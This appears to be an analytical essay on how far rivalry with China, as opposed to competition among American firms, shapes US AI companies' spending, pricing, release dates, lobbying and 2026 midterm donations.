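Shareholders don't simply reward spending. In April 2026, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Meta and Microsoft all raised their spending plans on the same evening. Fortune (2026) reported that Alphabet's shares rose almost 7%, Meta's fell more than 6% and Microsoft's barely moved. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) describes how Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% in October, their worst trading day ever, even though its cloud revenue had more than doubled. Its total revenue and earnings had missed forecasts, and investors worried that AI was shrinking its search business. Microsoft's shares rose about 4% that week because its cloud business had grown 48%.

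So investors want AI revenue to grow quickly, and they get nervous when costs grow faster. Companies still have a reason to build quickly, because one that is short of computing capacity has to turn customers away. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said in October that demand still exceeded supply. Executives at Amazon and Microsoft have also explained their spending by the opportunity AI offers, without mentioning China. Fitzgerald quotes an Amazon executive who admitted that spreading the investment over 25 years "might be more convenient", but said the company didn't live in that world and called AI a once-in-a-lifetime opportunity. A year earlier, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had attributed higher spending to the "massive opportunity ahead", according to Fortune (2025).

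Companies that hope to sell shares to the public have another reason to hurry. In September 2026 Anthropic was preparing to list that autumn, in what investors expected to be one of the largest technology listings ever, while OpenAI had said it was unlikely to list before 2027. The Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻 reported in *OpenAI和Anthropic开打“价格战”，同日推出“廉价模型* (2026) that investors guessed Anthropic would time its prospectus to follow a new model. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), David Karpf doesn't doubt that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is sincere when he warns about the dangers of racing, but points out that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay the listing.

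In 2016, Brockman was worrying about a candidate who earned $800,000 a year at Facebook. Karpf writes that Anthropic's competitors now pay top engineers eight- or nine-figure salaries. Researchers who can choose their employer often want the most computing power and the best model to work on, so a company that falls behind risks losing the people it needs to catch up.

### After DeepSeek's R1

DeepSeek released its R1 model on January 20, 2025, and alarmed American investors by nearly matching OpenAI's best reasoning model at low cost. The release gave American companies a reason to spend more, because China was closer than they had thought, but also a reason to spend less, because DeepSeek had apparently needed few chips.

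The American companies spent more after DeepSeek released R1, but they had planned to anyway. Microsoft had announced $80 billion of data center spending for its financial year more than two weeks before the release. OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to invest up to $500 billion in data centers, the day after the release, and it must have taken longer than a day to arrange. In October, Bloomberg's *Meta, Microsoft Test Investors With AI-Fueled Spending Surge* (2025) reported that quarterly spending at Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft had risen 89% in a year. Some of the increase may have been a response to DeepSeek, but the companies attributed it mostly to customer demand.

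R1 may have had more effect on release dates. Altman welcomed the competition and said that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". OpenAI's next reasoning model, o3-mini, came out eleven days after R1, but that release at least was on schedule, because OpenAI had said in December that it would launch o3-mini around the end of January. Altman's statement is the best direct evidence that a Chinese model made an American company hurry, but it concerns launch dates, which a company can change much faster than its research.

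### After Kimi K3

Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, American time. *Another 'DeepSeek moment'?* (Liu, 2026) reports that the model came close to the best American ones, and that some in Silicon Valley feared China's lag had shrunk from months to weeks. Nvidia lost about $111 billion in market value on the next trading day. Investors were again asking whether America needed to spend so much.

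Capital spending plans for 2026 offer a test because the four big spenders update them every quarter. The figures below, in billions of dollars, come from Fitzgerald for January, July and October, and from *'Magnificent 7' earnings rush reveals AI spending surge* for April.

| Company | January | April | July, after K3 | October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | about 200 | 220 | 220 |
| Google | 175–185 | 180–190 | 195–205 | 195–205 |
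| Meta | 115–135 | 125–145 | 130–145 | 135–145 |
| Microsoft | 140 or more | 190 | 175 | 170 |

At the midpoint of each range, the total rose by about $65 billion between January and April, but by only about $22 billion between April and July. The build-up therefore seems to have been well under way before K3. But Microsoft accounts for most of the first rise, and its January figure is only Fitzgerald's estimate. The other three companies raised their plans by about $15 billion in April and $37 billion in July, which would fit a response to K3.

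A response that fast is unlikely, because the companies gave their July figures within about two weeks of K3's release, and they order chips and buildings far in advance. By the end of September, Google alone had $924 billion in future purchase commitments. The table at least shows that a cheap and impressive Chinese model didn't lead the four companies to spend less.

### A price war with two fronts

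K3's effect on prices is easier to see. In July, about 750,000 words of output from Anthropic's Fable model cost $50, compared with $15 for K3 and 87 cents for DeepSeek's V4-Pro, according to *maxxing puts OpenAI and Anthropic IPOs at risk* (2026). American businesses had started looking for the cheapest model that could do each job.

The American companies then made a series of concessions:

- The day after K3's release, Anthropic dropped a plan to take Fable 5 out of its subscriptions and charge for it by use, according to the Chinese technology site 钛媒体's *月之暗面K3，撕裂全球AI溢价叙事*.
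- On July 30 OpenAI cut the price of its small model GPT-5.6 Luna by 80%.
- In August Anthropic cancelled a 50% price rise for its mid-range model, and Google launched a new version of Gemini Flash at half the price of the old one.

Max Woolf, a data scientist, doubts in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (2026) that American rivalry alone explains such a large cut. Woolf concludes from an OpenAI chart of model quality against cost that Luna would have lost to DeepSeek's V4-Pro without the cut. *Kimi涨价、OpenAI降价* (2026), a Chinese business article from 虎嗅网, reports OpenAI's explanation that its models had become cheaper to run, but attributes the cuts to both Chinese and American competition. Both explanations can be true, since lower running costs help a company afford the price cuts that competition requires.

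But the price war had started before K3. In the week before K3's release, OpenAI lifted some usage limits and repeatedly reset its customers' allowances, while Anthropic extended access to Fable 5 until July 19 and raised the weekly limits on its coding tool by half. 新智元's *Kimi逼得两大巨头改变定价？* (2026) describes this as a fight for users, whose long tasks also produce valuable training data. K3 may have led Anthropic to make its temporary offer permanent, but Anthropic would have been tempted to do so anyway because OpenAI was taking its customers.

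Price competition could either slow AI development or speed it up. Ara Kharazian, an economist at the payments company Ramp, said that the price war is reducing OpenAI's and Anthropic's ability to profit from AI. Lower profits could eventually leave them with less to spend on the next model. In the short run, though, Chinese competition can increase the pressure from investors. *Moonshot is creating new winners and losers in the AI trade* (2026) quotes one market analyst's figure of $314 billion cut from valuation estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic after K3. Before listing, both companies needed to convince Wall Street that their businesses would last, and a better model is an obvious way to do that.

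### Releases on the same day

The American companies' releases follow one another closely. Woolf's timeline of the two companies' major launches and price changes from late June to the end of September includes these new models:

| Date in 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| June 26 | GPT-5.6 | |
| June 30 | | Sonnet 5 |
| July 24 | | Opus 5 |
| September 1 | | Fable 5.1 |
| September 3 | GPT-6 Astra | |
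| September 22 | GPT-6 Sol and Luna | Opus 5.5 |
| September 29 | GPT-6.1 Sol | |

Three of Anthropic's four launch dates fell within four days of an OpenAI launch. If Anthropic had picked its dates at random from that period, three or more would have landed that close about 6% of the time. This suggests the companies may time their launches around each other, but the sample is tiny and four days is an arbitrary cutoff. Both companies might also prefer the same weeks for other reasons, such as avoiding August holidays.

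The exception was Opus 5, which came out eight days after K3. Anthropic could have moved up the release in response, but customers had been expecting the model for some time, and a company can't train a large model in eight days. The timing fits either a reaction to K3 or a release that was already due.

September's launches are better evidence of what sets the pace. On September 22, OpenAI and Anthropic released models within hours of each other, days after Amodei had called for a slowdown and Altman had supported him. Nolan (2026), in *What AI slowdown?*, notes that these were cheaper models and not a major step up in ability, so neither company was plainly breaking its word. When GPT-6 Sol disappointed, OpenAI replaced it within a week. With the new version, OpenAI also halved its charge for rereading earlier text in a conversation, making it the same share of the input price as Anthropic's.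 Woolf calls the pattern "a clear tit-for-tat".

Chinese models put pressure on both companies, especially at the cheap end of the market, but day to day each company seems to watch mainly the other. The evidence for this is stronger for launches and prices than for the underlying research, whose schedule the companies keep secret.

### The route through Washington

The best reply from supporters of the rivalry explanation is that China affects the companies mainly through Washington, where officials grant them electricity, building permits, defense contracts and light regulation partly to beat China.

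Suppose competition with one another makes American companies want to build 100 data centers in a year, but power shortages and permits limit them to 60. If officials who fear China ease those limits enough to allow another 20, that fear accounts for the 20, even though no executive changed plans because of a Chinese model. Companies that already wanted to move as fast as possible would also benefit most from the extra capacity, so fierce competition at home makes this indirect effect larger.

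Hood's remark that demand exceeds supply supports this reply, because it means companies would build more if they could. But Hass says the Trump administration often cites China when approving projects, and an official who does so may have wanted the project anyway for the jobs, the tax revenue or the campaign donors.

Washington also can't remove every obstacle. Microsoft cut its 2026 spending plan by $5 billion in October because outside suppliers were late in delivering computing capacity. Earlier in the year, its chief financial officer, Amy Hood, had attributed $25 billion of the budget to the rising price of memory chips. Faster permits for power plants would not have made those chips cheaper. They matter more for projects that have the chips and the money but are still waiting for electricity, which is where officials' fear of China could do most to speed up American AI.

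## Who uses the China argument in Washington, and what for?

For most of the past decade, American technology companies have cited China when they asked officials for help or lighter regulation. Defense contractors cite China to win orders, and officials cite it to explain their decisions. It's much easier to find out who makes the argument and what they want than to tell whether it changes anyone's mind.

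### Three periods of one argument

The main study of how the technology industry has used the race with China is *When the Chips Are Down* (April 2026), by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Liu, Snell and Shakeel Hashim. They trace the argument through congressional hearings, industry papers, submissions to the government and newspaper advertisements, and compare the speakers' claims with what they stood to gain and what China was doing. One of the four also reported the findings in the Transformer article on how Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race.

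After Beijing published its national AI plan in 2017, technology companies cited Chinese competition to resist regulation, and defense companies cited it to sell AI to the Pentagon. Under President Biden, officials came to believe that whoever reached AGI first might dominate permanently, and restricted China's access to advanced chips. The second Trump administration still talks about a race but defines winning differently. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". David Sacks, the venture capitalist who was Trump's "AI czar" until March 2026, said that winning means the world runs on American technology.

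The paper concludes that companies used the story of a race with China to promote policies as different as export controls, military contracts and lighter regulation, and that the story rests partly on misreadings of what China wants. It accepts that some people who tell the story are "true believers with legitimate concerns".

Hashim also edits Transformer, which is funded mainly by Coefficient Giving, a foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy. The foundation also funded some of the policy work the authors describe, including research centers that influenced Biden's officials and a fellowship that placed AI specialists in Congress and federal agencies. Transformer discloses this. The authors are partly criticizing the foundation's grantees, so the funding doesn't obviously bias them toward their conclusion. But the foundation worries about catastrophic risks from AI, and people who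 want AI regulated have a reason to discredit the main argument against regulating it.

Ó hÉigeartaigh had gone further in earlier work. He wrote, in a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, that the story of the two countries racing to dominate the world through AI started as a fiction and in important ways still is one. Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that the story of China racing to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". This claim is about that particular kind of race, not all competition in AI. Chinese leaders do talk about international competition in AI, and DeepSeek's founder wants both AGI and a smaller American lead, but Beijing's plans don't include the idea of a single winner who gets there first and rules afterwards. "Promoted" is also easier to support than "constructed",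 which suggests that somebody invented the story on purpose.

### What they asked for

The table shows what companies and their allies wanted on five occasions. Its sources are Transformer, the AI Now Institute (a research group critical of the large technology companies), and *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026), by the law professors Arbel and Tokson.

| Who and when | The argument | The request |
|---|---|---|
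| Mark Zuckerberg to the Senate, 2018 | Restrictions would mean "falling behind Chinese competitors" | Looser consent rules for facial recognition |
| A lobby group for Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook, 2021 | Four antitrust bills would help foreign rivals and weaken national security | No new antitrust laws |
| A website that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for, 2024 | The bill would "let China take the lead on AI" | Defeat of California's SB 1047 |
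| OpenAI to the White House, 2025 | American AI must prevail over Chinese "authoritarian" AI | Faster data center construction, more government use of AI, and looser copyright rules for training |
| Trade groups, lobbyists and advertisers, 2025 | "We can't let China get the upper hand" | A ten-year ban on state regulation of AI |

Zuckerberg had prepared his argument. An Associated Press photographer took a picture of his notes, which included an answer in case a senator asked about breaking up Facebook: "break up strengthens Chinese companies." He may still have believed it, since people also plan how to say things they believe.

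In 2023, AI Now traced the China argument through antitrust, data privacy and public funding. In 2021, a group of former security officials warned that antitrust laws could hurt America in its technology contest with China. Politico found that all twelve signatories had ties to organizations funded by or linked to large technology companies. Chinese regulators were also fining Alibaba and Tencent and writing new data protection rules at about that time, though people making the argument tended to assume that Beijing left its own companies alone. This is a better objection than Facebook's self-interest because it concerns what China was doing.

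Companies later used the argument to ask for government help as well as to resist rules. In a second account, the AI Now Institute calls this the "AI arms race 2.0", which includes subsidies, public investment and export controls. OpenAI was an early example. According to a New Yorker report cited by Transformer, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim "was just being used as a sales pitch". In a 2015 email to Elon Musk, Altman had also used the Manhattan Project comparison to describe the project he wanted to start himself.

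Military suppliers have the most direct interest in the China argument. Scale AI won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022. The day after Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang, then head of the company, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". Wang had also told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times more on AI than the United States. He may have meant government spending only. If he meant all spending, he was almost certainly wrong, since private investors put about twelve times as much into American AI as into Chinese AI in 2024.

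OpenAI's 2025 submission for the administration's AI Action Plan mentions China more than 30 times and invokes it in every policy proposal. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* quotes the submission's warning that the Chinese Communist Party is "determined to overtake us by 2030". Some of the requests do bear on the rivalry. A country that can't power its data centers will have trouble staying ahead, and Chinese developers may well train on copyrighted books whatever American courts decide. But although OpenAI cites China in support of every proposal, the rivalry probably didn't determine what the company proposed. Someone who started with the Chinese threat and worked out what America needed would probably find at least one measure that was bad for OpenAI.

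### How often it works

Invoking China gets mixed results in Washington, although Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer that people there can "attach the word China to anything" and get it done.

SB 1047 was the first American proposal to make AI companies test their most powerful models for safety before releasing them. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, as its opponents wanted, but his main stated objection was that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, whatever they were used for. The House passed the ban on state AI regulation in May 2025, with supporters warning that America would otherwise lose to China, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. Biden had rejected the use of the China argument against antitrust enforcement in 2021, when he declared in an executive order that the answer to foreign monopolies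 was "not the tolerance of domestic monopolization".

Companies may influence which arguments lawmakers hear more than how they vote. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) analyzed 15 hours of testimony from six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Leach sorted the 21 witnesses by background and identified the stories they told about AI and the kinds of regulation those stories supported. Most witnesses represented the technology industry, and alternative approaches were portrayed at the hearings as anything from infeasible to anti-American. Leach starts from a critical view of the industry, and this method can't show which testimony persuaded a senator.

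Companies can also use the China argument to support opposite policies. In July 2026 executives at Anthropic and OpenAI privately warned officials that Chinese companies were catching up by distilling American models, and people in Washington were talking about banning open-weight models. On July 24 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, published a letter arguing that open models were vital to American leadership. More than 100 companies signed, including Google and Microsoft, but Anthropic did not, according to the Internet Governance Project's *Colliding AI Governance Narratives* (2026). A ban would have removed cheap competitors to companies that sell closed models and hurt the many companies that build on open ones. Companies that cite China are just as divided over chip exports.

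### The order that Trump postponed

In spring 2026 the White House came close to adopting a modest form of AI oversight. Anthropic had declined to release its Mythos model to the public because it was so good at finding weaknesses in software. In April, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called the heads of Wall Street banks to an urgent meeting about the model, as Binkley and O'Brien (2026) report in *Trump says he's calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI*.

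Officials from several agencies spent weeks negotiating an executive order. Under the draft, companies could give the government access to their most powerful models for up to 90 days before release. The scheme was voluntary, and the drafters wrote that nothing in it should count as a licensing requirement. Technology companies still pressed to cut the 90 days to 14, according to Pigman (2026), in *Who killed Trump's AI order?*

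Kahn (2026) reports in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* that Anthropic and OpenAI both indicated they favored the order's vetting system. More than 60 of Trump's own supporters, including his former adviser Steve Bannon, signed a letter asking him to go further and approve powerful models before companies could release them. In a poll by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI safety, 79% of Republican voters wanted the government to test models before release.

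Sacks had left his White House post but still attended briefings on the order, and officials thought he supported it. He began to object on the night of May 20, the day before the planned signing. The next morning he phoned Trump without telling the White House staff. The White House called off the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some executives were already on planes to Washington. One official said Sacks had "derailed it", according to Lawfare.

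Accounts of the other calls conflict. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reports that Musk and Zuckerberg spoke to Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. Musk said that Trump spoke to him only after declining to sign the order, and Meta said the same of Zuckerberg. Semafor's *Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg derail Trump AI order* reports that industry opponents also appealed to sympathetic officials at the National Economic Council and on the vice president's staff.

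Sacks reportedly told Trump that a voluntary review could turn into a mandatory one, slow American companies and help China. Trump mentioned only the last of these concerns to reporters, saying "We're leading China, we're leading everybody" and that he didn't want to get in the way of that lead. A source gave Axios a simpler explanation, that Trump "just hates regulation". Sacks had also raised objections that don't depend on China. Earlier that month, he argued on his podcast that government approval would solve "a problem that didn't really exist", because companies were already keeping such models from the public. He also said that "doomers", people who fear disaster from AI, wanted to build a permanent bureaucracy.

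Some officials also cited China in support of the reviews, arguing that without them China could manipulate the new models to attack the United States.

On June 2, twelve days after the cancelled ceremony, Trump signed an order in private. Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, describes the text as nearly identical to the leaked draft. The main change was to cut the review period from 90 days to 30. According to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026), Sacks secured the shorter period, kept the scheme voluntary when others wanted it mandatory, and got it limited to advanced models. The order gave agencies until August 1 to work out the details, as Rubin, Gass and colleagues (2026) explain in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*.

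### Was China the reason?

Sacks's concern about speed had some basis. Epoch AI estimates that the American lead averaged about four months in 2026. Delaying every release by 90 days would have used up about three-quarters of that lead, and a 30-day delay about a quarter. But companies already spend time testing models before release, and a government review could have run alongside those tests. Companies could also have declined to take part, and any delay would also have held up Chinese developers who learn from American models.

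The revised order is equally consistent with fear of China and dislike of regulation, because a shorter review gives up less of the US lead and is also less regulation. To tell which motive mattered, we would need to know what Sacks and Trump would have done if China had no AI industry. Sacks opposes federal regulation of AI on several grounds, and Trump had never been keen on the order, so they would probably have tried to weaken it anyway.

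The episode also doesn't fit well with the idea that AI companies cite China and the government obeys. The review would have applied first to the most capable models, and two of the companies that make them supported it. Its opponents included an investor and, by some accounts, the heads of two competing AI companies. Meanwhile, agencies fought over who would run the tests. "Everyone hates each other in the political tech space," one official told Axios. Elites were competing with one another, and China was one of the arguments they could use.

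The White House didn't always put speed first. It had already cited national security to stop Anthropic from giving more companies access to Mythos, the company's best model. So officials were willing to hold back a model when they saw a specific danger in it, even though they wouldn't risk a voluntary 90-day review in May.

### An interested witness can be right

When people in Washington stand to gain from the China argument, their word for it is weaker evidence, but the argument may still be true.

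Critics who list companies' contracts, investments and donations have given good reasons to ignore what the companies say about China. To show that the companies are wrong, the critics need evidence about China itself, such as the government's failure to pool its chips. For example, someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that China is a serious threat in AI should stay at 50% after hearing a lobbyist say it is, if the lobbyist would say so nine times out of ten whether or not it was true. Hearing the same claim from an official with nothing to gain should raise the estimate from 50% to 80%, if the official would make it eight times out of ten if it were true and twice out of ten if it weren't. Neither speaker's motive lowers the estimate below 50%.

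Some officials with no obvious financial stake believed the China argument. In January 2025, Axios described its private conversations with senior Biden aides who were about to leave office. The aides had some worries about ethics, misinformation and lost jobs, but said that "every move, every risk" was about keeping China from getting ahead in AI. Private remarks are better evidence of belief than a speech, although officials talking to reporters may also be thinking about how history will judge them.

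Their belief grew out of concern about AI's dangers, not a sales pitch. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes how officials in 2021 and 2022 first worried about the misuse of advanced AI in general, then came to focus on China as the country most likely to misuse it or reach AGI first. Jason Matheny, one of the people behind the chip controls, had studied threats to human survival at Oxford. But even officials with no money at stake could pick up beliefs from people in the industry who had some. Transformer counts Eric Schmidt and his policy group among the influences on them, along with research centers that Open Philanthropy funded.

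### When fear of China changed a decision

The order of events can rule out news from China as the cause of some decisions. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI safety on January 20, 2025, the day DeepSeek released R1. Sacks then said R1 showed that Trump "was right to rescind the Biden EO". Trump had promised the repeal beforehand, so R1 can't have caused it. Sacks was citing China to justify a decision that Trump had already made. On May 21, 2026, the news that morning was Sacks's objection, and Trump likewise seems to have learned nothing new about China.

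A decision that hurts powerful American companies is better evidence that fear of China shapes policy, because those companies wouldn't have asked for it. The clearest example is the chip export controls of October 2022, which cost American chipmakers sales. The officials responsible gave the same reason for the controls in private as in public, and fear of China almost certainly changed their decision. But the controls were meant to slow China, and they did nothing directly to speed up the United States.

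Fear of losing AGI to China does not seem to explain why Washington dropped its AI rules. Biden's officials worried more about a Chinese AGI than Trump's advisers did, yet in 2023 Biden ordered AI companies to share their safety test results with the government. Trump's advisers were more doubtful that AGI was near, and Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

Trump's advisers could answer that they define winning differently, as getting the world to use American technology. By that definition, the US could lose the race by adopting rules that slow American sales, even if AGI is decades away. Someone could sincerely believe this, but it also suits people who invest in technology companies. Sacks has invested in xAI, Meta and Amazon, Krishnan was a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, and Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, was a managing director at Scale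 AI.

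## What do AI donors spend, and what does it buy?

Some of the people who cite China in Washington also pay for election campaigns. Headlines about their money often confuse what donors have promised, what a group has received and what it has spent. Super PACs are campaign groups that may raise and spend unlimited sums but may not give money to candidates. They have to file accounts with the Federal Election Commission (FEC), so readers can tell these amounts apart. The nonprofits that work alongside them are harder to track because they don't have to name their donors.

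### Pledges, receipts and spending

Leading the Future, the largest network that wants light regulation, started in August 2025. Transformer reports that it set out to back candidates "aligned with the pro-AI agenda" and to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". It also wants a single national AI law to override state laws.

Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) shows that the group received $50.1 million in donations by the end of 2025, nearly all of it from one firm and one married couple. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz gave $25 million, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million. The startup Perplexity gave $100,000. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* reports that Andreessen Horowitz and its two founders added $25 million in early 2026.

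By April 2026 the network said it had raised more than $140 million. The FEC data collected in Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* show only about $76 million from outside donors, excluding transfers between the network's committees. The other $64 million could be pledges or gifts to the network's nonprofit, Build American AI. The network spent $37.6 million campaigning in 50 federal races, about half of what its committees had received, and had just over $20 million left after the election.

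A rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Its nonprofit, Public First Action, announced in June that it had raised $80 million (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026). *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave it $20 million early in the year and has since doubled that to $40 million.

Anthropic gave money to Public First Action on the condition that it not go toward elections, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). But Transformer's *Jobs and Democracy PAC* shows that Public First Action passed $15.4 million to the network's Democratic super PAC. The nonprofit can meet Anthropic's condition by using other donors' gifts for elections, but Anthropic's money still helps by covering other work, which frees up those gifts. Outsiders can't check the arrangement because the other donors are secret.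 Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* criticizes Public First Action for this secrecy and notes that Leading the Future's nonprofit had not sent money to super PACs. The criticism is more credible because Transformer's main funder worries about AI risk.

Meta concentrates on state elections. Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* reported that Meta put $45 million into one group, the American Technology Excellence Project, and was putting $65 million into two newer ones. The filings in ProPublica's database of such groups show only $46 million in gifts from Meta over two years, which may include gifts to groups that Meta doesn't run. The database's pages on the two newer groups, *Forge the Future Project* and *Making Our Tomorrow*, show receipts of $2.8 million each. The filings may be out of date, or Meta may not yet have given all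 it promised.

| Network | Announced, or reported in the press | Receipts in filings | Campaign spending in filings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | more than $140 million | about $76 million | $37.6 million |
| Public First | $80 million | $20.7 million (Democratic arm only) | about $26 million |
| Meta's state groups | $110 million | at most $46 million from Meta | $2.1 million (two newer groups only) |

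Meta's groups also cite foreign competition. Brian Baker, who runs the American Technology Excellence Project, said states needed legislators who would "champion our tech future, not cede it to global adversaries", according to Quartz (2025).

Technology companies had given to Trump before any of these groups existed. His 2025 inauguration fund raised a record $239 million. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Qualcomm each gave $1 million, as did Sam Altman and Alex Karp, the chief executive of the defense contractor Palantir. Those eight gifts made up about 3% of the fund.

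All of these sums are small for the industry. AI super PACs on every side spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together invested that much about every fifty minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

### Donors who disagree about rules and agree about China

Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million in donations from AI companies, executives and investors to super PACs and nonprofits before the midterms. The center, which wants stricter limits on political money, describes the donors as a very small group buying influence over how the government regulates them. However, the donors spent much of the money opposing one another.

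The biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the state's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, and ran for Congress in 2026. Leading the Future's Democratic arm spent $8.2 million against him, according to Transformer's *Think Big*, and Public First's Democratic arm spent $15 million supporting him. OpenAI's president helped pay for the campaign against Bores, while some OpenAI employees gave to Public First, as did employees of Google and Anthropic. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*.

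Citation Needed's *Public First* mentions critics who suspect Anthropic of promoting rules that would help its own business. This is possible, since a rich company can afford to comply with rules that would burden a small competitor. But the claim that AI companies simply pay to avoid regulation doesn't easily explain both networks.

The safety-minded donors also want America to stay ahead of China. Amodei has called for tighter chip export controls and warned that China "could surpass us economically and militarily" if it built powerful AI first. Few people at Leading the Future have proposed anything as ambitious as the plan in his 2024 essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*. Under that plan, a group of allied countries would develop AI quickly while denying their rivals key chips. Authoritarian countries could then share the economic benefits if they became liberal democracies, or else face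 a military with superior AI.

Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), whose money comes from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, funded research centers including CSET and the RAND Corporation, which, according to Transformer, influenced Biden's China policy. Three officials who helped create the 2022 chip controls, Jason Matheny, Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan, had worked at CSET or the White House science office. Open Philanthropy also gave OpenAI $30 million, and the foundation's former chief executive joined Anthropic in 2025.

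Donors who want opposite rules both cite China, so knowing who gave the money doesn't tell us who will make that argument. They may all believe that China is dangerous, or they may all have noticed that officials listen when somebody mentions it. Either way, donations can't be the whole reason the argument is so common.

### Jobs, fellowships and think tanks

Donors can also influence policy through the people who make it. Several of Trump's AI advisers came from investment firms or AI companies. Vice President JD Vance once worked for an investment firm owned by Peter Thiel, who co-founded Palantir, and Thiel gave $15 million to support Vance's Senate campaign in 2022. Jacob Helberg, the commissioner who said in 2024 that China was racing toward AGI, has advised Palantir's chief executive and is now an under secretary of state.

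The other camp worked more through fellowships that place people in congressional offices, such as the Horizon Fellowship, which Open Philanthropy helped fund. Few congressional staff understand AI, so a fellow can be useful to an office and also bring in the concerns of the program's funders.

An official who has spent ten years investing in technology will probably think technology companies are good for the country, and may favor them without a bribe or even a phone call. This makes it difficult to separate the influence of money from that of belief. Thiel's support helped Vance win office, but Thiel may have chosen Vance because they already agreed.

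Companies also support the think tanks that officials consult. Meta's published list of organizations it worked with in 2025 includes the Atlantic Council, Brookings, the Center for a New American Security and the Hudson Institute, as well as civil liberties groups that often criticize technology companies. The list doesn't give amounts, and Meta says it doesn't always agree with these organizations. Some of the analysts most skeptical of the idea of a race, such as Kyle Chan, work at Brookings.

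Defense contractors have a more obvious interest in rivalry with China. In early 2025 researchers at the Quincy Institute, which favors military restraint, counted at least $34.7 million that large military contractors had given to the top fifty American think tanks over about five years. That is roughly $7 million a year, less than Leading the Future spent on defeating Bores. But a think tank that depends on such gifts may avoid questions that would upset its donors, and readers couldn't detect that from any single report.

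### What the money did in the 2026 midterms

Bores lost the primary in June, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future had kept one opponent out of Congress without changing the district's likely vote on AI. The race may still have frightened other state legislators who were thinking of writing an AI law, an effect that can't be seen in election results.

After the primaries, the industry mostly avoided close contests. Sledge calculated a week before the November election that only 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. In the general election, Leading the Future spent the most on Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. It spent $5.2 million on her campaign, about half of it through a new committee for candidates who supported data centers, according to Transformer's *Building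 the Future*. Graham lost to her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline."

Gage lists the main results for each network outside Leading the Future's safe seats:

| Network | Democrats it backed | Republicans it backed |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Jared Moskowitz won | Darline Graham, Aaron Flint and Laurie Buckhout lost |
| Public First | Manny Rutinel, Brian Poindexter, Bob Brooks and Scott Wiener won | Pete Ricketts won; Carlos De La Cruz, Rhett Marques, Alex Mealer and Scott Singer lost |

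All five Democrats won and seven of the eight Republicans lost, whichever network backed them. In Florida's 25th district, the networks backed opposing candidates. Public First spent almost three times as much on Singer as Leading the Future spent on Moskowitz, and Moskowitz won. Democrats gained more than forty House seats that night, so party mattered far more than AI money.

The same caution applies to two smaller groups that want to make AI money a liability for candidates. Guardrails Alliance, which has money from technology workers and teachers' unions, and Tomorrow Together, led by Democratic strategists, ran a combined eleven campaigns against candidates, all of whom lost. Both groups opposed Senator Jon Husted, so the campaigns targeted ten people. Nine of them were Republicans, and it was a terrible year for Republicans.

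Win rates can also make a donor look more powerful than it is. The founders of Leading the Future copied Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, which claimed to have backed the winner in 86 of 93 races in 2026. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White 2026) shows that Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were already the favorites, but only 10 of 18 competitive races. About half of the $154.5 million Fairshake spent backed candidates who lost. White argues that such groups get much of their leverage from lawmakers' fear of them, and the 2026 results gave lawmakers less reason to be afraid. Even Altman said in October that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working.

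The industry did worst where voters decided policy directly. They voted against data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Goldman Sachs then warned of temporary bans that could affect about 45% of planned American data center expansion (Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*). If those bans happen, local voters will have slowed American AI more than any federal safety rule has so far.

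### Does the China argument work on voters?

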